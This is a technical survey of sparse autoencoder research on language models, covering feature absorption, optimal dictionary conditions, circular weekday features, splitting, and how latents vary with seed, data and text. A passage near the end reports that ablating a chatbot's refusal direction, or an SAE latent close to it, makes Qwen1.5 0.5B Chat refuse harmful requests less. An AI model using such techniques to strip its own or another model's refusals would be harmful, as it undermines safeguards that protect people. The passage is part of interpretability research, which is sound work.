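Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption is an artifact of the training objective, not a fundamental limit of SAEs. Their results support this, but their new objective also introduced a different target error. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that SAEs will learn the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes matching pursuit SAEs for hierarchical features, but in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests these SAEs had poor F1 scores despite high explained variance.

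### Conditions that every optimal dictionary meets

Absorption is one consequence of a more general result. Dorrell derived conditions that any local minimum must satisfy in L1 dictionary learning with non-negative codes, dictionary columns of length 1 and the best possible code for each activation. These conditions apply even if the data did not come from a sparse model.

To check latent $i$, take the activations on which it is silent. For each one, list the strengths $z_j$ of all the latents, divided by their averages $\bar{z}_j$ over the whole data. The first condition is that

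$$\big(1 - \cos(d_i, d_j)\big)_j \;\in\; \text{convex hull of } \big\{ (z_j/\bar{z}_j)_j : z_i = 0 \big\},$$

where the convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the listed vectors. For a single pair, latent $j$ must sometimes reach at least $1 - \cos(d_i, d_j)$ times its average strength while latent $i$ is off.

The true dictionary for dogs fails the condition. The "labrador" latent is always zero when "dog" is off, so the condition can hold only if $\cos(d_1, d_2) = 1$, meaning the two columns are the same. The true dictionary fails because the "dog" latent can fire a little less on labradors without any strength becoming negative, while the "labrador" column takes over the missing part. The merged dictionary passes easily because each latent fires only when the other is off.

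Feature splitting can also satisfy the condition. If a wide dictionary replaces a "maths" latent with latents for algebra, geometry and other branches, and only one branch occurs at a time, no latent implies another. Dorrell proves that such mutually exclusive latents satisfy the condition whenever their columns are perpendicular and some activations contain none of the categories. Absorption is then a form of splitting in which one category is "none of the others". A trained dictionary is not a local minimum of this loss if a specific latent always fires with a general one, but the absence of such pairs does not show that the network lacks hierarchies.

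A second condition concerns what the dictionary leaves out. Let $s$ be the part of each reconstruction error along one of the error's principal directions $u$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$-\cos(d_i, u) \;\in\; \frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\,\big[\min s,\; \max s\big],$$

with the minimum and maximum taken over activations on which latent $i$ is off. If the missing feature never varies while the latent is off, the interval shrinks to a point. This is what forces an optimal "dog" latent to take on some of a missing "labrador" direction. A weaker dependence has a one-sided effect. If "yellow" reaches full strength only in "daytime", the missing "yellow" direction causes a problem only if it points partly against the "daytime" column.

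The objective also explains why some latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 fire on 10% to 50% of activations and come in pairs with opposite dictionary columns. The pairs disappear when codes can be negative. Dorrell solved the case where a single variable moves activations along a line. For a small penalty, the best dictionary uses one latent if the variable takes its lowest value more than half the time, and otherwise can use two with opposite columns.

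With enough latents, a dictionary can merge concepts even when neither implies the other. If "red" and "triangle" are independent but sometimes occur together, a third latent for "red triangle" can replace the two separate latents and lower the L1 penalty. Dorrell shows that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, the best solution needs only one active latent per activation, pointing straight at that activation, and none for activations within $\lambda/2$ of the bias. Real SAEs have far too few latents to reach this limit, but the result means that widening an L1 dictionary need not bring it closer to the true features, even though it reduces hedging.

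### Testing the conditions on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the first condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On the kind of web text used in training, none of about 14 million ordered pairs of latents violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff for how often a latent must fire raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and still none violated it. A limited search over sets of up to 100 latents also found no violations.

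Dorrell then applied the same SAE, without retraining, to other layers:

| Layer | Share of variance left unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Violations generally increase with distance from layer 8, but they do not closely track reconstruction quality. Layer 10 has the worst reconstruction but only three violations.

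Changing the text gave a similar pattern. Other English web text and English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. On French text, a latent that had responded to foreign words in English text fired almost everywhere. Grammar latents then fired only when that latent was on, though on the training text they had fired almost entirely without it. The hierarchy was not present in training and came from using the SAE on unfamiliar data. The second condition gave clear violations only on code and at layer 10.

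These results fit the theory, but the pairwise test is easy to pass. It can be enough for the specific latent to fire strongly without the general one on a single activation, and an imperfect encoder could cause that by accident.

Failing the test is a useful warning that the SAE no longer suits the data. But passing it does not show that the latents are true features, because in the dog example the merged dictionary passes and the true one fails.

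## What is learned when a concept is not a single direction?

In the dog examples, "dog" and "labrador" each had a direction, even when training failed to find it. But if a concept varies around a circle, no single column can represent it, so there is no true dictionary for an SAE to converge to. A population-optimal dictionary still exists, but it depends on how many latents the trainer chose, and infinitely many dictionaries may be equally good.

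### Circles in language models

A concept that takes two numbers to describe may still be two separate features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its space splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions. Latitude and longitude might be reducible in the first way, and a set of dog breeds with one direction each in the second. Points spread uniformly around a circle form an irreducible feature, because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position to at most two values, and no straight line contains more than two of the points.

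Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for features that are not a single direction. They grouped dictionary columns that had high cosine similarity, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. When they ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by a measure of irreducibility, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few other interpretable examples, and were unsure whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

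They also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answers 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B answers 29. At the token for the starting day, the experimenters replaced the activation's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 answers only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the calculation.

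Later work describes other curved concepts, or feature manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports curves and surfaces for age, temperature, colour and dates in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation gradually from one value of a concept to another changed the model's output gradually.

### Splitting a circle

Suppose activations lie uniformly on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has $k$ evenly spaced decoder columns of length 1. Only one latent may fire, and the SAE reconstructs each point from the nearest column. A TopK SAE with $K = 1$ does this if its encoder is the transpose of its decoder.

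For a point at angle $\varphi$ from the nearest column, the best code is $\cos\varphi$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$. The angle is uniform between $-\pi/k$ and $\pi/k$, so the mean squared error is

$$\frac{k}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/k}^{\pi/k}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi \;=\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{k}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{k}.$$

| Latents ($k$) | Arc on which each latent fires | Mean squared error, one active latent | Mean L1 cost of exact reconstruction, two active latents |
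|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.003 | 1.003 |

Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the error to about a quarter, but no finite dictionary reduces it to zero. A larger dictionary therefore always has a lower loss, which it reaches by replacing each latent with narrower ones. This is feature splitting, even though the data contain no narrower concepts for the new latents to represent.

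Rotating all the columns by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so every rotation of the dictionary is population-optimal. Even unlimited data would provide no basis for choosing one rotation over another. Two training runs could therefore return different latents that are equally valid.

Whether splitting continues endlessly depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. If two latents may fire at once, four columns at right angles can reconstruct every point exactly, so extra latents no longer reduce the squared error. But they still reduce an L1 penalty. With the best possible codes, the average penalty is $(k/\pi)\tan(\pi/k)$ (last column of the table), which falls towards 1 as $k$ grows. The choice of rotation remains arbitrary in both cases. In a real SAE, the circle would also compete with other concepts for a limited number of active latents, so using two on every point would leave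 fewer for those concepts.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports that when ReLU SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off with far fewer latents. The penalty alone cannot explain this, because moving a point outwards just scales its ideal codes. The encoder is probably the cause, because a ReLU latent needs a threshold to fire only on a narrow arc, and points further from the centre cross that threshold over a wider arc. Varying distances may be the realistic case, since Engels and colleagues found that the weekday structure in GPT-2 was closer to a cone, with a radius that depended on a separate "intensity" direction.

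### How many latents could a curved concept take?

If splitting a common concept keeps lowering the loss, an SAE may spend latents on it instead of learning rarer concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models this as a problem of allocation. Suppose feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ and has loss $L_i(n_i)$ when the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents. If each latent serves only one feature and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, training minimises

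$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

A feature with a single direction needs only one latent, so if all features were like this, an SAE with $N$ latents would learn the $N$ most frequent ones. For curved features, suppose that the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents represent it, and that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features learned grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so the number of features per latent tends towards zero. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, where only the most frequent feature was curved and $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

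A circle is much less of a problem. With one active latent, its error falls as $1/n^2$, so $\beta = 2$. If the most frequent feature were a circle, every other feature were a single direction, and $\alpha$ were 0.5, the circle would take just under 2,000 of a million latents. Concepts with more dimensions are harder to cover. When $n$ directions are spread over a $D$-dimensional surface, they are about $n^{-1/D}$ apart, and the error grows with the square of that distance, so $\beta = 2/D$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the harmful case would begin above four dimensions. Nobody knows $\alpha$ or the shapes of most concepts in real networks, and the researchers leave open whether trained SAEs are in this situation.

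### A ring or seven points?

The circle calculation assumes that activations fill the whole circle. If they occupied only seven points, one for each weekday, seven latents could reconstruct them exactly with one active at a time. Splitting the latents further would not help, and rotating the dictionary would increase the error.

Engels and colleagues saw nothing between adjacent days in most of their plots. But they found that "very early" and "very late" moved a weekday towards the previous or next one, as expected if the model represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B.

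They reproduced the shifts, but clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3°, while adjacent days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. They then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday halfway towards a neighbouring day, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long move in a direction outside the weekday plane, taken from the difference between "late" and "early" phrases, changed it by one to two hours.

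They also looked for activations between the days in about 33,000 excerpts from web pages. Positions for the same day varied widely, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that shift left seven distinct clusters.

The model's behaviour also changed in steps. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily around the ring at layer 2, later activations changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response. The gradual changes that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reported at layer 19 therefore do not show that the model represents values between the days.

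For weekdays, the evidence favours seven states arranged in a circle. An SAE with seven weekday latents could identify those states correctly, but an analyst who read the latents separately would miss the order of the days, which appears only in the angles between the columns. Weekdays are discrete, however, and Gupta and colleagues did not test concepts such as colour or temperature, whose activations may well fill the space between named values.

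### What trained SAEs do with curved concepts

An SAE could represent a curved concept with a small, fixed group of latents that spans the concept's subspace. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls this capture. The SAE could instead tile the concept, with different latents covering different regions. Tiling is called shattering when the regions barely overlap, and dilution when many redundant latents overlap and no small group accounts for the concept.

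The researchers first trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on 48 synthetic shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could fire at once. The shapes shattered when fewer could fire and were diluted when more could.

They then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, including Matryoshka SAEs, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known concept, they added latents one at a time in order of usefulness and measured how well the group reconstructed the concept. The fit kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the concept's dimension, so none of the SAEs captured the concepts compactly. A little of the excess arises because latent activations can't be negative, which means a circle centred on zero needs at least three latents instead of two. When the concept was calendar years, most SAEs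 learned some latents that responded to the last digit, and so fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

Tiling makes it risky to steer with a single latent. Suppose the weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and an analyst tries to change Monday to Tuesday by adding the "Tuesday" column. The result points halfway between the two days and is 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. To reach Tuesday, the analyst must also remove Monday. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, the model was most sensitive to small changes in the regions between the days.

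Recovering the whole concept requires finding the latents that jointly represent it. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their dictionary columns, which assumes that latents for the same concept point in similar directions. But columns that span a plane or cover distant arcs may be perpendicular. For colours, days and temperature in Llama, grouping latents by whether they tend to fire together or tend not to matched the known concepts better than cosine similarity did. Even these groupings are unreliable when one latent helps represent several concepts.

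### The same problem in mixture models

Statisticians have a similar problem when they count clusters. A Gaussian mixture model describes data as coming from some number of bell-shaped components. A Bayesian analyst can put a prior on that number and update it with the data. If the true components are Gaussian, the posterior concentrates on the right number as data accumulate.

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, prove that this fails when the components have even slightly the wrong shape. If the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed components, then for every finite $k$,

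$$\Pr(k \text{ components} \mid x_1, \dots, x_N) \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty.$$

The theorem requires that mixtures of the assumed components can approximate the true distribution as closely as we like, and that the prior gives some weight to those approximations. It also has technical conditions on the family of components, which Gaussians meet.

In the proof, the posterior concentrates on distributions close to the true one as data accumulate. Mixtures with at most $k$ components cannot get arbitrarily close to the true distribution, so their posterior probability goes to zero for any fixed $k$. Similarly, $k$ columns with one active latent cannot reduce the error on the circle below a fixed positive value.

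The common cause is that adding more parts of the wrong shape can always improve the fit. But the theorem does not apply to SAEs, because their trainers fix the number of latents and compute no posterior over it. Latents therefore split further when the trainer chooses a larger SAE, not when an SAE of fixed size is trained on more activations.

The closest parallel is a version of the theorem in which the analyst caps the number of components. The posterior then typically concentrates on the cap, so the analysis returns the number the analyst chose. Similarly, when an SAE uses all its latents, that is only weak evidence that the network has at least that many features.

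Individual clusters can still be useful when the number of clusters is wrong. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, used simulations and gene expression data to study ordinary sample sizes. They found that a misspecified model can greatly overestimate the number of clusters but often still gives interpretable results.

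### Can larger dictionaries find the basic parts?

One hope for SAEs was that a large enough dictionary would contain a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this hope by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. It cites an earlier example of splitting, in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

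They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it worsened, the latent duplicated information that the smaller SAE already had. The highest cosine similarity between the new latent's column and any column in the smaller dictionary predicted the outcome fairly well, so they used it to sort the remaining latents.

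In GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", and where it fired, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. Larger dictionaries therefore split old latents and also capture some information that smaller ones missed altogether.

Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To test whether such latents have parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary columns of the first. With 2,304 latents and about four active per column, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variation among 49,152 columns. Using four of 2,304 random directions for each column would explain only about 5%.

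The parts were often interpretable. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the original from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, though the wrong options were random latents and probably easy to reject. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

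This is good evidence that latents in a large dictionary are not basic units, but weaker evidence that their parts are. On the circle, each of 16 columns is an exact sum of at most two columns from a dictionary of four, but those four aren't fundamental, because any rotation of them would work equally well. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete and indivisible dictionary, and they don't claim to have found the basic units. They recommend choosing the size that works best for the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

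### Each encoder assumes a geometry

Hindupur and colleagues attribute the limits on what a latent can detect to how the encoder treats the output of its linear function. Most designs move that output to the nearest point in a permitted set, which consists of all non-negative codes for ReLU and only those with at most $K$ active entries for TopK. The permitted set and the linear function together determine the region where each latent fires.

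| SAE | Where a latent fires | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | in a set of wedges | concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | near a learned point | distance separates concepts |

SpaDE, their own design, measures the squared distance from the activation to each of a set of learned points and multiplies these distances by a negative constant. It then finds the code closest to the results among those with non-negative entries that add up to 1. The code can have any number of active latents, and each latent can cover a bounded region.

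The first experiment used clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. Some clusters were far from the origin and easy to separate with a straight line, while others were closer in. ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected an outer cluster perfectly, but their F1 score never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE detected both perfectly.

In a second experiment, five clusters occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $K$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so no single $K$ suited all five clusters. The other SAEs used more latents for the clusters with more dimensions.

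The results were similar in trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, ReLU and JumpReLU detected different parts of speech best at different levels of sparsity, while SpaDE had a perfect detector for each. On the image model DINOv2, SpaDE had the best detector for each of the ten object classes, and some of these detectors were perfect.

These experiments show that the choice of encoder can hide or reveal a concept, but the comparison favours SpaDE because the concepts were mutually exclusive, which suits an encoder based on distance to a point. In language models many concepts are present at once, and an activation that combines several may be far from the point for each of them. SpaDE also does not remove splitting, because it covers a region with many local latents. Hindupur and colleagues warn that these latents can become too specialised, and they do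 not present SpaDE as the best SAE for every purpose.

### Could splitting reveal a real hierarchy?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that splitting may reflect how concepts are organised. Meaning is often hierarchical, so a small dictionary's "punctuation" latent and a larger one's "comma" latent could both be correct at different levels of detail. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds such levels into the SAE. *Tree SAE* (2026) also learns explicit hierarchies, partly because an ordinary SAE may have separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

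Some evidence supports this reply. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) sets out requirements for a good hierarchy and applies them to SAEs trained on visual data. The learned features generally supported sensible hierarchies, but absorption systematically made the hierarchies worse, both when a general latent stopped activating and when it only activated more weakly.

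Splitting alone cannot show whether the network has a general concept or narrower ones. By Dorrell's conditions, a general latent can disappear even if the network has the general concept. Narrower latents can also appear where the network has no narrower concepts, as the circle example shows.

Interpretable labels also do not show whether a network has separate categories or a continuum. If an SAE divided a continuous circle of colours into arcs, an analyst could probably find a reasonable name for each arc, and for the smaller arcs in a larger dictionary. The activations near the borders between latents are more informative. If the network has separate categories, the borders should fall in gaps between clusters, and moving them into a cluster should increase the error. An evenly filled circle has no gaps, so the borders can shift without increasing the error. By this test the weekdays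 look like real categories, since Gupta and colleagues found seven clusters with little between them.

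## Do the features change with the seed, the amount of data or the text?

An analyst can retrain an SAE and see which features change, even without knowing the real network's true features. Changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights, tests for optimisation error and tied minima. Changing the amount of data tests for sampling error, and changing the kind of text tests for directions that depend on how often concepts occur.

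### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both runs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the dictionary columns. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

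Such a low figure could mean that every latent is somewhat unreliable, or that some are reliable and others are not. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, which helps distinguish the two cases. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each other run, about 1% would be missing from all eight other runs. About 35% were missing, so some latents come back in most runs and others hardly ever do.

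Latents that don't reappear in a second run can still be interpretable. One of them fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fired, yet the latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

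A similarity of 0.7 is far more than chance would produce in hundreds of dimensions, but it allows two directions to be 45° apart. In the example of absorption, the merged "labrador" column is half "dog", yet it would count as a match because its similarity to the true "labrador" direction is 0.71.

Overall scores can also hide changes in individual features. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on synthetic data with known features. Across three seeds, 55% of the features switched between recovered and not recovered at a standard threshold, while the average similarity between each feature and its closest dictionary column changed by at most 0.0054.

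### Which latents come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappears across runs. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on the same billion tokens. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a column with a similarity of at least 0.7.

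The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionary was half the size and the test left out the encoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off latents from each group. Unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so they switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged the SAE's reconstruction far more, and it did more harm to GPT-2's predictions when they put the reconstruction back into the network. Unstable latents therefore contribute little on average. The concepts behind them may still matter, because a concept that occurs once in ten thousand tokens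 can barely affect an average over all tokens.

A control experiment suggests that stability reflects something GPT-2 learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score well.

Unstable latents also have some structure. In each run, their columns concentrate in much the same part of the activation space. The main axes of one run's unstable columns account for another run's unstable columns almost as well as the second run's own axes do. The runs seem to divide this shared region into latents differently.

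Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data with 32 dimensions. They let 80 features point anywhere in the space and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This resembles the circle, whose columns can rotate freely, except that here the 20 features had definite directions that the SAEs failed to find consistently. In GPT-2, the unstable columns fill the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, far more than a plane's two. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable latent.

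The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off, at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Either tied minima or local minima that training cannot leave would produce such a plateau.

The number of active latents can matter much more. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, with 64, 128 or 256 latents active and three seeds for each setting. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents matched in all three runs with 64 active, 56% with 128 active, and 3% with 256 active. With 256 active, most latents rarely or never fired, but even among the others only about 16% were stable.

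The theory of sparse codes suggests why. Activations in Pythia-70M have 512 dimensions, and two codes with 256 active latents each can differ in 512 entries. This is the limit at which codes can still be unique, even without noise. With a small reconstruction error, many different codes can fit the same activation.

### Similar columns, different active latents

Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs can share a dictionary and still activate different latents on the same input. They also measured agreement in both dictionaries and active latents on Pythia-160M, using SAEs with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time.

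| | TopK | Signed TopK | Signed, multi-step encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.148 |
| Cosine similarity of dictionaries between runs | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.797 |
| Overlap of active latents between runs | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that only about 23 of the 40 latents active in one run correspond to active latents in the other, so if an analyst listed the concepts active on a token, about 17 of the 40 entries would change with a second training run.

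Much of the disagreement probably comes from latents without a close counterpart. Lim and colleagues found that the activity of matched pairs of stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90. An analyst could therefore be more confident about when a stable latent fires than the overall overlap suggests.

The multi-step encoder had raised the overlap to 0.997 on synthetic data. Surprisingly, on both Pythia and the image model DINOv2 it had the lowest agreement, even though it also had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, since the encoder is flexible enough to reconstruct well.

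Misspecification could also explain this result. The synthetic activations were sparse sums, so a better fit brought the runs closer to a single answer. If Pythia's activations include curved concepts or parts that are not sparse, a more flexible encoder may be able to fit them in many equally good ways. A better optimiser would fix the problem if poor optimisation caused it, but not if misspecification did, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

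### How much data is enough?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data should learn the same directions as one trained on all of it. They proved that the two SAEs' directions converge as the data grow, under four assumptions:

- Both runs have the same population loss, which requires the same architecture, preprocessing and distribution of activations.
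- The sample losses approach the population loss at all parameter values at once.
- Training approaches the minimum of the sample loss as the data grow.
- All minimisers of the population loss have the same encoder and dictionary directions, apart from their order.

The proof applies the convergence argument for pseudo-true parameters to each run separately. Trainers can make sure the first assumption holds, and the second is usually reasonable. The seed studies cast doubt on the other two, because if both held, runs with different seeds should agree closely once they had enough data. Under the theorem, the shared directions need not be the true features.

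Ghosh and colleagues tested how much data SAEs need in practice by training them on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and comparing each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B. A latent has a consistent partner if the encoder and dictionary pairings match it to the same latent in the reference SAE. A strict match also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

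| Training tokens | BatchTopK, consistent partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, consistent partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction levelled off much sooner. It was only modestly worse than the reference with 5 million tokens and generally very close with 25 million. Someone who stopped training when the reconstruction curve flattened would therefore stop while the dictionary was still changing. The sandwich formula predicts this pattern if the loss is nearly flat in some directions, because parameters can then vary a lot with little effect on the loss.

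The improvement in the table may come partly from longer training, not just from lower sampling error. A run that uses 5 million activations once each, in batches of 2,048, lasts about 2,400 steps, while the reference run lasts about 244,000. Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of steps as fixed, which is hard to reconcile with using each activation once.

The results of Lim and colleagues also suggest that training time matters. Of the latents they could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Their runs with different seeds all trained on the same data, so the increase cannot come from the runs' samples becoming more alike.

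The runs that Ghosh and colleagues compared may also have started from the same weights. In two of their three example matched pairs, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. If the runs did share starting weights, that may explain some of their agreement at 5 million tokens, and runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

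### Web text and conversations

The first assumption in the theorem fails when the kind of data changes. Ghosh and colleagues saw this when they picked activations to be as varied as possible instead of at random. At 5 million tokens, the selected Gemma activations were 29% longer on average than those in the full data. SAEs trained on such selections usually had latents that were easier to describe, but they reconstructed ordinary activations worse.

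By Buja and colleagues' criterion, a direction that changes with the text is evidence against the model only if both texts contain the concept. An experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot, illustrates how hard that condition is to meet in practice.

In 2024, researchers studied the chatbot's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations makes the chatbot refuse less. The researchers trained two SAEs on the chatbot, each with 32,768 latents. They trained one on 400 million tokens of web text and the other on 400 million tokens of conversations between people and chatbots.

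The SAE trained on conversations had a latent close to the refusal direction. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate the direction better than this single latent did. Removing the latent's direction suppressed refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest latent in the web-text SAE worked less well and often fired on harmful words such as "bomb" instead of at the end of harmful requests.

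The choice of text mattered more than the choice of network. An SAE trained on the base model (the network before chatbot training) using conversations approximated the refusal direction better than one trained on the chatbot using web text.

These results could be a sign of misspecification. The web-text SAE had too few latents to give each concept its own, so it may have mixed refusal into a general latent for harm, much as one latent mixes "dog" and "labrador" in proportions that depend on the data. But web text may also contain too few harmful requests for an SAE to learn refusal from, in which case a correct model would fail too. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because changing the text also made refusal more common. It also used only one SAE for each combination of network and text, so the seed may account for some of the difference. Under either explanation, the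 lack of a clear refusal latent in the web-text SAE was not evidence that the chatbot lacked the concept.

### Do common concepts survive a change of text?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs recover the concepts that are most common in their training data. They assume that activations are exact sparse sums of true features, and consider a dictionary with $m$ latents, fewer than the number of features. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all features outside the $m$ most common. Their theorem says that a dictionary with a loss close enough to the minimum approximately recovers every feature for which

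$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. Two SAEs trained on different texts should then share the features that are common in both.

The theorem assumes that the number of active latents is right and that every feature sometimes occurs without any given other feature. "Labrador" and "dog" violate the second assumption, because "Labrador" never occurs without "dog". A separate theorem covers such hierarchies, but it guarantees only that latents fire at the right times, not that their columns are correct.

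The guarantee can also be weak. If the probability of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-1.5}$, the number of features the guarantee covers grows only as $m^{1/3}$, where $m$ is the number of latents. With 16,384 latents, it covers about 25 features multiplied by an unknown constant. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

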